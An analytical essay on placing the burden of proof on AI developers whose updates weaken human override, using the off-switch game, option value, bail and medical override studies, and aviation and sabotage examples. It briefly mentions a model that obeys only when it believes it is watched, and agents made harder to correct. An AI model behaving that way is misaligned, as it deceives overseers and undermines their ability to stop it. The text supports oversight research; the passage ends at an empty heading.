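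Some laws also reverse the usual burden. In criminal law, a reverse-onus clause requires the accused to disprove part of the case. Canada's Supreme Court struck one down in *R v Oakes*, a drugs case, because it conflicted with the presumption of innocence. Reversals are less troubling in commerce. In Britain, if a product is found to be faulty within six months of sale, the retailer has to show that it wasn't faulty when sold. After six months, the buyer has to show that it was. A developer seeking to release an update is closer to the retailer than to the accused, since it risks a delay rather than a conviction.

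Advocates of AI safety have made a similar proposal. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an online essay, criticises the practice of presuming a model safe unless outside testers find it dangerous. It argues that developers should have to present evidence of safety to a government body or an approved reviewer.

*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, develops this into a system of regulation for high-risk AI. A regulator would choose categories of risk and set a limit for each, and the developer would have to show that the risks stayed below those limits. The suggested limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The paper presents these figures only as illustrations and gives no period for them, which matters because 1 in 100,000 a year is a much looser limit than 1 in 100,000 over a system's lifetime.

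The developer's evidence could come from the model's behaviour, its internal workings or the way it was trained. In one proposed test, the developer would have to tell apart two models that give identical answers, one of which follows instructions only when it believes someone is watching. The paper would also consider the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans, which might include a switch that lets a government halt a dangerous experiment. It recommends related work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

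The risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023 is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. *Affirmative safety* would make the duty to justify binding, but only for advanced systems that could cause harm on a national or global scale. That would probably exclude an ordinary payments agent.

### Is the burden a ban in disguise?

Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe might amount to banning it, because nobody knows what would count as proof. A regulator that took the requirement literally would have to refuse every model. One that took it loosely might demand thousands of pages that only large companies could afford to prepare. It might also accept proof of something narrow, such as that the model never prints a racial slur, which has little to do with whether the model is dangerous.

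Supporters of the burden concede part of this. *Shifting the burden of proof* acknowledges that no one can yet say concretely what evidence would establish safety beyond a reasonable doubt. *Affirmative safety* found no examples of research on models' internal workings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and few formal guarantees for the most advanced systems.

Testing alone can't prove that advanced AI is safe. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 attempts, a developer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a single failure. It can't run realistic trials of a global catastrophe. The objection is therefore strong against a general duty to prove safety.

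This objection is much weaker against a burden that applies only to impairing changes. The payments developer would have to show that faster payments were worth a slower halt, not that its agent was safe in every respect, and it can test much of what it has to show. For example, 59 successful drills in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the halt fails less than 5% of the time. The developer would still have to estimate how often the clerk will need the halt and how much each failure would cost, but the company's records of past fraud could help with both.

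A refusal would also leave the earlier version running. The company would keep paying its suppliers at the old speed, and the clerk would keep her 5-second halt. The refusal would block an improvement, whereas refusing to license the agent in the first place would have left the company without the agent.

Keeping the earlier version can have serious drawbacks, though. The update might also close a security hole, or a bank might change its systems so that the old version no longer works. The developer can sometimes release the urgent repair separately. If it can't, B should include the value of the repair. With L still at 19, raising B from 1 to 19 would raise the acceptable probability of harm from 5% to 50%.

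If the developer can't produce any useful evidence, the burden does block the update until it can. The disadvantage of keeping the old version grows over time. A company that keeps last month's model for another month may hardly notice, but one that is still using it three years later could be far behind its competitors. A regulator that refuses an update should therefore be willing to reconsider when the developer has new evidence or when keeping the old version has become a much greater disadvantage.

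## Arguments for placing the burden on the developer

Placing the burden on the developer delays updates, including some that would have done no harm, so it needs good reasons. Its supporters can argue that the developer knows most about the change, chose to make it, and gains from it while others bear part of the risk. They can add that the ability to override a system lets people correct other mistakes, and that people may be unable to regain that ability once they lose it. Some of these arguments support only requiring the developer to produce evidence, while others support deciding against the developer if the evidence is inconclusive.

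### The developer knows most about the change

The payments developer wrote the update, has both versions and can measure how long each takes to halt. The company would have to build a test copy of its payment system to make the same comparison. Outsiders often know even less. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, observe that the companies building the most advanced AI disclose little about their testing. Those companies, or evaluators they hire, therefore do most of the checking that these systems are safe.

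Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, ask which side can get the evidence before a court more cheaply. By "burden of proof" they mean the burden of production. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows. The side with the burden presents it only if it is favourable, and the other side never presents anything, because it would gain nothing. The expected cost of giving one side the burden is therefore the probability that the evidence favours that side, multiplied by what it would pay to present it. The court should give the burden to the side with the lower expected cost.

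Suppose testing the halt would cost the company $30,000 and the developer $2,000, and 10% of such updates are harmful. The expected cost is $3,000 if the company bears the burden (10% of $30,000) and $1,800 if the developer does (90% of $2,000), so the developer should bear it. But if the company could run the test for $10,000, its expected cost would fall to $1,000 and the burden should move to the company, even though the developer could do the test for a fifth of the price. When nearly all updates are harmless, requiring developers to prove it each time produces a lot of unnecessary evidence.

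This is a good objection to a burden on every update, but it is weaker against a burden on impairing changes, because more of those will be harmful. If 30% were harmful, the company's expected cost would be $3,000 and the developer's $1,400. A developer with 100 customers can also test once for all of them. Most importantly, the model assumes that both sides know what the evidence shows. The company doesn't know that its halt now takes 4 minutes, so it has no reason to object or pay for a test.

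A developer's silence can also be evidence against it. Hay and Spier point out that if a defendant could easily prove it was careful, and knows it will lose without that proof, a court can infer from its silence that it was careless. A developer invites the same inference if it could measure in an afternoon how long a halt takes but reports no figure.

However, the developer doesn't know everything. Htin concedes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that developers can't monitor countless deployments or foresee every harm. Records of failures may be in a deployer's internal logs or covered by non-disclosure agreements. The developer's knowledge is therefore a reason to require it to produce evidence about the halt, but not about every possible consequence of a slower halt.

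Sometimes neither side understands what an update does. *Affirmative safety* treats poor understanding as a source of risk in itself, and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers had seen unexpected erosion on earlier flights, and Feynman warned that the success of those flights did not guarantee that later ones would be safe. If updates that nobody understands are released by default, the developer has little reason to investigate them.

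### The developer chose the change

The company didn't ask for a slower halt. The developer could have left the halt alone, or kept it fast by speeding up payments slightly less. Htin appeals to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. According to Htin, the developer would spend much less on building a system that people can understand than its customers would together spend on compensating for one they can't understand.

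Htin gives no figures for this claim, which is plausible for a halt that the developer can repair once for every customer, but less so for dangers that come from how one company uses the agent. For example, a company that lets the agent release $200,000 without a second signature can prevent most of the loss from a large fraud by lowering that limit, at almost no cost.

Under Htin's proposal, deployers would have to give the human a job that a person can realistically do, developers would have to show that the system is technically robust, and both would have to monitor it in use. The same reasoning suggests that whoever makes a change that weakens human override should justify it. A developer can't excuse an update that weakens a stop control by saying that the deployer could have installed a second one, unless the developer told the deployer that the first was now weaker.

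Htin would also create a rebuttable presumption that the developer was negligent when nobody can explain a harm. The developer could rebut it by showing that it had followed a recognised risk-management process. That would be a poor test of override. A developer could document every step of such a process and still release a system that takes 4 minutes to halt, so it should have to show how the halt performs.

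### The developer gains while others carry part of the risk

Faster payments help the developer win customers, but the company using the system bears the losses from forged invoices. Kierans and colleagues note that competition encourages AI companies to prioritize capabilities over thorough safety work. A developer that spends a month restoring the ability to halt its system within 5 seconds may lose sales to one that doesn't.

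Blame can also fall on somebody who had little control over the system. Htin cites a 2018 collision in Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving cars failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and killed her. Uber reached a civil settlement with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The charge had some basis, because the driver had been watching a television show, but someone else had designed the job, which consisted of watching a car drive itself. The payments clerk could similarly have to explain why 12 payments went out after she pressed the button.

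A sceptic might reply that markets and courts already deal with this. The company also benefits from faster payments, can change suppliers if the halt is too slow, and can sue over its losses. Courts sometimes hold a firm liable even when its competitors are equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

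Liability can give a developer too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds its assets. Suppose a developer with $10 million in assets considers an update that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100,000. An update that earned it $500,000 would look profitable. Nuclear power has a similar gap, because the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues observe that this cap doesn't limit the harm. Where the customer can see the losses and the developer can pay them, as with an ordinary payments agent from a solvent developer, liability may provide most of the incentive needed.

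A less obvious objection concerns incentives. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats lawsuits as a way to influence how people behave before any dispute arises. He finds that a dispute over one party's conduct has the greatest effect on that conduct when the other party bears the burden of proof. Existing law usually follows this pattern. For example, someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant was negligent. If the finding carried over to updates, placing the burden on the developer would make the developer less careful.

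Sanchirico's finding probably doesn't apply to permission to release, because it concerns litigation over what somebody did, whereas a burden that applies before release decides whether the developer may act at all. Under that burden, a developer that measures nothing can't release a change that weakens human override. The finding is a better objection to Htin's presumption, which would apply in court after the harm.

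### What override is worth

Knowledge, choice and incentives matter for almost any product. Override also matters because it lets people correct mistakes nobody foresaw, including mistakes in the update itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple model of this.

The paper models when a robot would have reason to leave its off switch working. The robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot can only estimate it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants only what is good for the human, so the same calculation gives the value of override to her.

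Without override, the best policy is to act if the average value of U is positive and to switch off otherwise. This yields max(E[U], 0), where E means the average over everything that might happen. An overseer who judges perfectly allows every good action and stops every bad one, which yields E[max(U, 0)]. Override therefore adds

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The value of letting a perfect overseer decide is never negative, because the overseer could always make the choice the robot would have made alone. It is positive whenever the action might turn out either good or bad.

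Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting without override is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. A perfect overseer would block only the bad outcomes, raising the average to 9, so override is worth 9 − 4 = 5.

Real overseers make mistakes. Let a be the share of good actions that the overseer wrongly halts, and b the share of bad actions that she misses. The value with override is then

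9(1 − a) − 5b,

and override helps only while this exceeds 4. An overseer who gets 20% of each kind wrong still achieves 6.2, so override is worth 2.2. At about 36% of each, it is worth nothing. If she missed 97% of bad actions, as the pilots in Perez's example miss unstable landing approaches, but never raised a false alarm, override would be worth only 0.15.

An overseer can also be worse than no overseer. Someone who halted half of all actions at random would achieve 2 instead of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare random halts to lightning strikes, because neither gives any information about whether the action was good. They also imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and conclude that the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

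For a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that override is worth

σ²r − |μ|c.

Here r measures how much more likely the overseer is to allow an action as the action gets better, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the overseer can tell good actions from bad. The second is the value that would be lost if her interventions were random. An update can therefore reduce the value of override by making it harder for the overseer to tell which actions are bad, even if the stop button is unchanged.

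#### Applying the model to the payments update

The payments update lets 6% of pending instructions go through despite a halt. If the overseer is otherwise perfect, this can be modelled as b = 0.06, and the expected value falls by 0.3, from 9 to 8.7. If the update also raised the value of each good outcome from 10 to 10.5, it would add 0.45, which is more than the loss, so the company should accept it.

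If the bad outcome is −5,000 instead of −50, the same 6% lowers the agent's value by 30 (0.1 × 5,000 × 0.06), from 9 to −21. The company would do better to switch the agent off, and an extra 0.45 from faster payments makes almost no difference.

The model therefore supports demanding a much stronger justification when the worst outcomes are very bad, even if the update weakens override only slightly. It doesn't support refusing every update that weakens override, since the update was worth having when the stakes were lower. It also doesn't show who should supply the justification, which depends on who has the evidence, who made the change and who would suffer the loss.

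Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a robot has more reason to accept correction when it is less certain what its user wants, but that too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Usefulness fell more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from. Developers of complex agents may therefore be especially tempted to make them more confident and harder to correct.

#### What the model assumes

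The model covers a single decision. It assumes that asking the human has no downside, that the robot's goals match hers exactly, and that she knows the value of the action. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps, and the AI either acts or asks at each one. In that version, the AI asks because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is uncertain about what the human wants. Retraining that altered those rewards could therefore change how often it asks.

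The assumption about knowledge matters most. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that always asking a perfectly rational human can be a mistake if the AI knows something she doesn't. In the paper's example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoffs for running the code are as follows:

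| Computer | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. A refusal is worth 0, so the overall average is +1. The pair does better if the AI runs the old code without asking, because that can lose at most 1, and asks only about the new code, which could crash the computer. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or +7/4.

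Giving the human more information doesn't reliably solve the problem. Garber and colleagues prove that it can cause the AI to ask less often under the best policy. However, if the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always leave the decision to her without loss.

This is a good argument for letting the payments agent pay small, routine invoices without asking, but a poor one for a slower halt. The example works because the AI fully shares the human's aims and judges the code correctly, whereas people most need a halt when an agent has the wrong aim or makes a bad judgement.

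### Losing override for good

A company that regrets an update to its payments software can go back to the old version if the developer still supports it. But a developer can't recall a model's published weights, and a hospital may need years to replace the staff who could plan its shifts by hand.

Economists have studied a similar choice about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea of a value in keeping a decision open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set it out in a simpler form. Someone can develop a tract of land now or later, but can't undo the development. The later benefits are uncertain now and will become known at the start of the second period. An owner who decides today has to rely on averages, but one who waits can choose after learning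 the facts. The ability to wait is worth

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]),

where D is the later benefit if the owner has developed the land and P is the benefit if the owner has preserved it.

If P is zero, this is the off-switch formula with D in place of U. Waiting for information plays the same role as a perfect overseer, so the value is again never negative, and it doesn't depend on disliking risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, left this value out because they just used the averages.

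Suppose a developer wants to remove the manual planning mode from a hospital's shift-planning system. This would save $20,000 in the first year, but the staff who use the mode would leave, and the hospital couldn't realistically go back to manual planning. After the first year, removal would be worth $100,000 if the automatic planner proves reliable (a 70% chance) and would cost $200,000 if it doesn't. The expected later gain is $70,000 − $60,000 = $10,000, so removing the mode today looks worth $30,000 in total.

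If the hospital waits a year to learn whether the planner is reliable, it can keep the manual mode if the planner is unreliable and remove it otherwise. Waiting is worth $70,000 on average. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth $60,000 ($70,000 − $10,000), and it costs the hospital the first year's saving of $20,000. The hospital should wait, even though removal looked profitable. If the first year's saving were $80,000, it should remove the manual mode now.

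As the OECD explains, the argument depends on uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more. The last condition may not hold for AI. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not the project went ahead. But developers learn a great deal about an update by releasing it, and they may learn little from a year's delay if nobody uses the new version. The usual answer is to release it to a few customers and keep the old version available. Similarly, a developer thinking of publishing a model's weights can host the model first and watch how people use it.

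Waiting can also cause permanent losses. The OECD points out that spending on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, is as irreversible as some environmental damage. If the payments update would have caught a fraud last month, the company may never recover that money. So irreversibility supports placing the burden of persuasion on the developer when releasing the update could do more lasting damage than delaying it. Publishing weights usually meets that condition, but not every update that makes a halt slower does.

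### Does the rule only protect the status quo?

People often prefer what they already have for no good reason. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose between combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58.3% chose to keep the unreliable service and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Likewise, an overseer used to being able to halt a system within 5 seconds may insist on 5 seconds, while one who has always had to wait 4 minutes sees no problem.

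Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone objects to changing a quantity in one direction and thinks changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad, they have to explain why its present value happens to be the best one. This test puts the burden on the person defending the status quo, rather than on the person proposing the change.

If the clerk objects to a halt that takes 4 minutes, we can ask whether one that takes 2 seconds would also be worse than her present one. She would probably welcome the faster halt, which means she isn't objecting to change as such. If she opposed both, she would need a reason, perhaps that a faster halt would cut off bank transfers halfway through.

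The same test helps assess the rule itself. Requiring developers to justify every change would favour the status quo, whereas requiring justification only for changes that weaken override favours override, because developers can strengthen it without asking anyone. That preference also needs a defence, because stronger override can do harm. For instance, if the developer let more people halt the agent, those people might halt more good payments.

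The off-switch model partly supports placing a special burden on changes that weaken override. With the original numbers, wrongly halting another 10% of good actions lowers expected value by 0.9, while missing another 10% of bad ones lowers it by only 0.5, so the rule guards against the less harmful mistake. Missing bad actions becomes the more harmful mistake once the bad outcome is worse than −90, and at −5,000 it lowers expected value by 50. The special burden is therefore easiest to defend where failures could be very harmful.

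Bostrom and Ord accept several reasons for keeping things as they are. For example, the United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement because switching to metric would cost so much, even if metric is better. But they point out that the cost of switching arises only once, while the benefits can be permanent. They also argue that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, because a change may turn out better or worse than expected. Anyone who objects to the payments update should therefore say what might go wrong and how bad it would be.

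They also accept that some present values come from a process that tends to get them right. For example, the ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to the best one because natural selection would have removed much worse ratios. A halt time that engineers chose after trials has some similar support, but one that reflects the servers a company happened to rent has none.

The reversal test can expose an objection that rests on habit, but it can't determine how fast a halt should be. Bostrom and Ord say that it gives a less definite answer for very large changes, and increasing the halt time from 5 seconds to 4 minutes is a 48-fold change. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord claim, and that they overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to meet its burden.

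### Would deployers or regulators judge better?

The developer can bear the burden of justifying an update without being the one who decides whether to accept it. The company knows what a forged invoice costs it, and a regulator can compare many systems without having a product to sell, so either may well judge the update better than the developer.

It makes sense for the company to judge risks that fall only on itself. But it can't accept risks on behalf of its suppliers or the public, so a regulator has a better claim to decide when a failure to halt the system would hurt them. The regulator would need information that no single developer has. Htin proposes that deployers report serious failures and near misses to a central database, which would help a regulator estimate how likely each kind of harm is. Insurers could also help, since they see claims from many firms and can charge higher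 premiums to those that lack cheap precautions.

A decision-maker can also divide the burden by question, as courts already do. Sanchirico notes that in a negligence case the injured person usually has to prove that the defendant was careless, while the defendant has to prove that the injured person's own carelessness contributed. For the payments update, the decision-maker could require the developer to show how the halt performs and why it couldn't get the same speed without weakening the halt, and require the company to supply its record of fraud. If the company refused, the developer shouldn't lose for lack of that record.

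The developer's better knowledge is a reason to make it produce evidence, but it doesn't determine who should lose when all the available evidence is inconclusive. The size of the possible loss and the chance of reversing it are better guides. If a failed halt could cause severe or permanent harm to people who never agreed to the risk, the developer should also bear the burden of persuasion. If the losses are small and the developer can restore the old halt the next day, a duty to measure the change and tell the company about it may be enough.

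## When weaker override can be justified

A developer that must justify weakening human override can sometimes do so. People may overrule a system that is right, some safeguards work only because nobody can easily switch them off, and a saboteur could use a stop button too. The developer might also want to protect the public from the people who control the override. Each of these reasons needs its own evidence, and none is enough if the developer could get the same benefit without weakening override.

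### When intervention makes results worse

Suppose the payments developer believes that the clerk keeps rejecting genuine invoices, so it proposes an update that would stop her from holding any payment below $5,000. Research on people who work with AI gives this proposal some support.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

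When people were better at the task than the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and the two together reached 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

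The evidence for the average loss is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. However, it reappears in newer work on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and again found that AI helped people, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the human or the AI alone. AI agents selected and coded the papers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

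In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The results are therefore evidence about the clerk's power to set aside one output, but much weaker evidence about her power to halt an agent that has gone wrong, which few experiments of this kind would test.

#### Overrides in court and on a hotline

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real overrides in 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so a simple comparison of the judges with the algorithm would mislead. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, which let the researchers estimate the missing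 outcomes by comparing stricter judges with more lenient ones. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than chance. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

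This is good evidence for limiting who may override a system, but choosing those people would be hard. The better judges had about as many years of experience as the worse ones, so seniority wouldn't identify them. The researchers had about 600 cases per judge, and a company with one clerk may never have enough data to tell whether she overrides well.

The bail study also tested an algorithm that was working as intended, whereas one used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a technical fault. Workers on a child-welfare hotline there saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call, and for a time some of the scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Many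 of the errors were small, so the case doesn't show how well the workers would have handled a serious failure.

A developer that measures only normal operation will miss the losses that override prevents during a fault. Suppose the clerk's mistaken holds cost the company $120,000 a year, but her holds would prevent $800,000 of losses if a fault made the agent pay the wrong accounts. Her power to hold payments is worth keeping if the chance of such a fault is above 15% a year (120,000/800,000). Ten years of records with no such fault wouldn't rule out a chance that high.

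#### Automation bias and the knee scans

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, makes override less useful because an overseer who trusts a wrong answer won't reject it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study in which this bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, presents this as a failure of the EU AI Act's oversight requirement.

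The full results are more favourable to the clinicians. Forty of them, from 20 hospitals, looked for torn ligaments in 200 knee MRI scans. Each read every scan in two rounds 14 days apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without, in random order. With the AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. They made 290 mistakes in 8,000 assisted readings, and in 132 of these (45.5%) a wrong diagnosis from the AI had misled someone who was right without it, but the AI also corrected 833 mistakes.

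The published breakdown also makes it possible to work out what override was worth:

| | Clinician's final answer right | Clinician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| AI wrong | 6.1% | 3.0% |

The AI alone would have been wrong in 9.1% of readings, while clinicians who were free to reject its diagnosis were wrong in 3.6%. They avoided two-thirds of its errors and rarely rejected a correct answer. A developer that removed their override because of the 45.5% figure would have more than doubled the number of mistakes. The setting was artificial, since the clinicians examined no patients and looked for a single injury, but the study shows why a developer needs results from its own system instead of an average across other people's systems.

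A developer also can't detect automation bias by asking users about it. The investigators interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them.

#### Improving the overseer's judgement instead

The knee study suggests that automation bias can be reduced without changing human override. The investigators simulated hiding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. Misled readings fell from 132 to 77, while corrections fell only from 833 to 806. Another simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that hiding advice helped when the human was better than the machine, but not when the machine was better.

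In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, DellAcqua found that recruiters who worked with a low-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance, which suggests that the best joint results may sometimes require a worse AI. Developers are unlikely to sell a worse AI on purpose, but they can divide the work so that people concentrate on the cases they judge well. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues links this kind of division to better joint results, though it can't show that the division caused them.

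To justify the $5,000 rule, the payments developer should have to show that the clerk's holds do more harm than good at this company, after allowing for rare faults, and that neither better training nor hiding the agent's weakest recommendations would fix the problem. Even then, the evidence would support removing her routine veto over small invoices, but not her power to halt the agent.

### Override that exists for show

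In a 2022 article on government algorithms, the policy scholar Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight that official policies expect of them. Requiring human oversight can then legitimise a flawed algorithm, because the agency can point to the person in charge instead of fixing the algorithm. *Humanwashing* (2026) makes a similar complaint about marketing. Its title, a play on "greenwashing", refers to using labels such as "human in the loop" to make a product look better than it is.

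Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviewed and approved the plan. This is nearly the opposite of the argument a developer could draw from his work to defend its update, that removing an override loses nothing if the override protects nobody. Taking a useless veto away from a clerk may make the arrangement more honest, but the company would still be using the same flawed agent, without anyone able to veto its decisions.

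The developer may also have caused the problem, for example by making approval requests so frequent that users click through them without reading. *Beyond Automation*, which discusses responsibility in medicine, observes that clinicians can't supervise a system if they lack the knowledge, authority, time, information or independence to challenge it.

Responsibility for overseers' working conditions is often split. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. But some causes of the bias come from the organisation that uses the system, such as how it motivates and manages its staff. A developer that wants to remove an ineffective override should therefore show that the override failed under decent working conditions, and say what will protect people in its place.

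In some places, no suitable overseer exists. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania and similar settings, where radiologists are scarce. Its main attraction is that it can run without a trained reader on site. If every scan had to wait for a radiologist, some patients might get no screening. Brown and Yamoah nevertheless want human override to be a structural requirement, because a patient whom the software wrongly clears goes untreated and can infect others.

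A staff shortage might justify an update that removed human review of scans at a clinic that already had a reader. But the developer would have to show that the clinic couldn't send only the doubtful scans, and those of patients who ask for a second opinion, to a radiologist elsewhere.

### Protections that people cannot easily defeat

Aviation has the best-known examples of machines that take control from a person to protect that person. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn or misjudge how close the ground is. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out over Arizona.

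A system meant to act when a pilot is unconscious would be useless if it waited for permission. Its designers still kept an override. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre or switch the system off, and the system acts only at the last moment, when a conscious pilot would normally have reacted already.

Flight-envelope limits keep an airliner within the range of speeds and angles at which it flies safely. On modern Airbus airliners, the flight computers normally stop the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or raising the nose until the wings stall, however far the pilot moves the stick. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near the limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can go past it.

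The Airbus limits depend on working sensors. In November 2014, frozen sensors caused the computers of a Lufthansa A321 to wrongly detect an approaching stall and push the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled it, and they had to keep pulling back on the stick until they disabled the faulty protection by switching off part of the air-data system. European regulators then told other crews which units to switch off if the same thing happened to them. This incident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed that pilots need a way to override an automatic protection and need to know in advance how to use it.

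An AI developer could make a similar case for some limits. Fraudsters often persuade staff to send money to a new bank account. The payments developer might therefore make the agent refuse to pay any account whose details changed within the past day, even if the clerk insists. Because this weakens human override, the developer should show that staff do approve such frauds under pressure, that the rule rarely blocks an urgent genuine payment, and that somebody can lift it if the records are wrong. If approval by a second employee would stop nearly as many frauds, the developer should require that instead.

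The comparison with aircraft works less well for limits on stopping. A pilot can't stop an airliner in mid-air, so the designers had to decide who controls it while it keeps flying. The payments agent can usually stop. A rule that prevents the clerk from forcing through a risky payment still lets her stop the agent. Preventing her from stopping it would need a much better reason.

### Stop buttons that attackers can press

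In August 2023, saboteurs in Poland halted about 20 trains by broadcasting the railway's emergency stop signal by radio. The signal was a series of three tones, and it worked no matter who sent it. Checking the sender would have prevented the attack, but a check can also delay a genuine warning or block it if the equipment fails.

Attackers may also want to disable a stop. In 2017, malware reached the emergency shutdown controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It shut the plant down, apparently by mistake, which led to its discovery. If it had stayed hidden, the attackers might have been able to prevent a shutdown when the plant needed one. A developer that replaces an open stop channel with a secure one may therefore make override more reliable as well as slower.

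A more ordinary reason to weaken override is to prevent accidental halts. Suppose someone halts the payments agent by mistake once a month, costing the company $3,000 in late fees each time. A confirmation screen would prevent 11 of the 12 mistakes a year and save $33,000, but it would add 10 seconds to every halt. If the agent sends two payments a minute, one extra payment goes out for every three halts. With two genuine emergencies a year and payments of $20,000, the company would lose at most about $13,000, so the screen is worth having. If the agent sends forty payments a minute, nearly seven extra payments go out per halt and the possible loss rises to about $267,000 a year, so the screen would be a bad idea.

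Halting a system can do damage even when it is the right decision, as when a chemical plant is shut down too abruptly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and hospitals had to postpone operations. Halting an AI system that allocates hospital beds or balances a power grid could have similar effects if nothing takes over. The developer may want to slow such a halt so that the system can hand over its work in an orderly way.

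Before accepting a slower halt, a decision-maker should ask the developer how often false alarms or attacks are likely, how much damage each would cause, and why a fallback wouldn't solve the problem. A hospital system could freeze the current bed plan and pass new admissions to staff. A grid controller could hold its last safe settings for a few minutes while operators take over. These fallbacks would let people stop the AI at once without stopping the service. To guard against attacks, the developer could check the overseer's identity when she starts her shift instead of when she presses the stop button.

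### Override in the wrong hands

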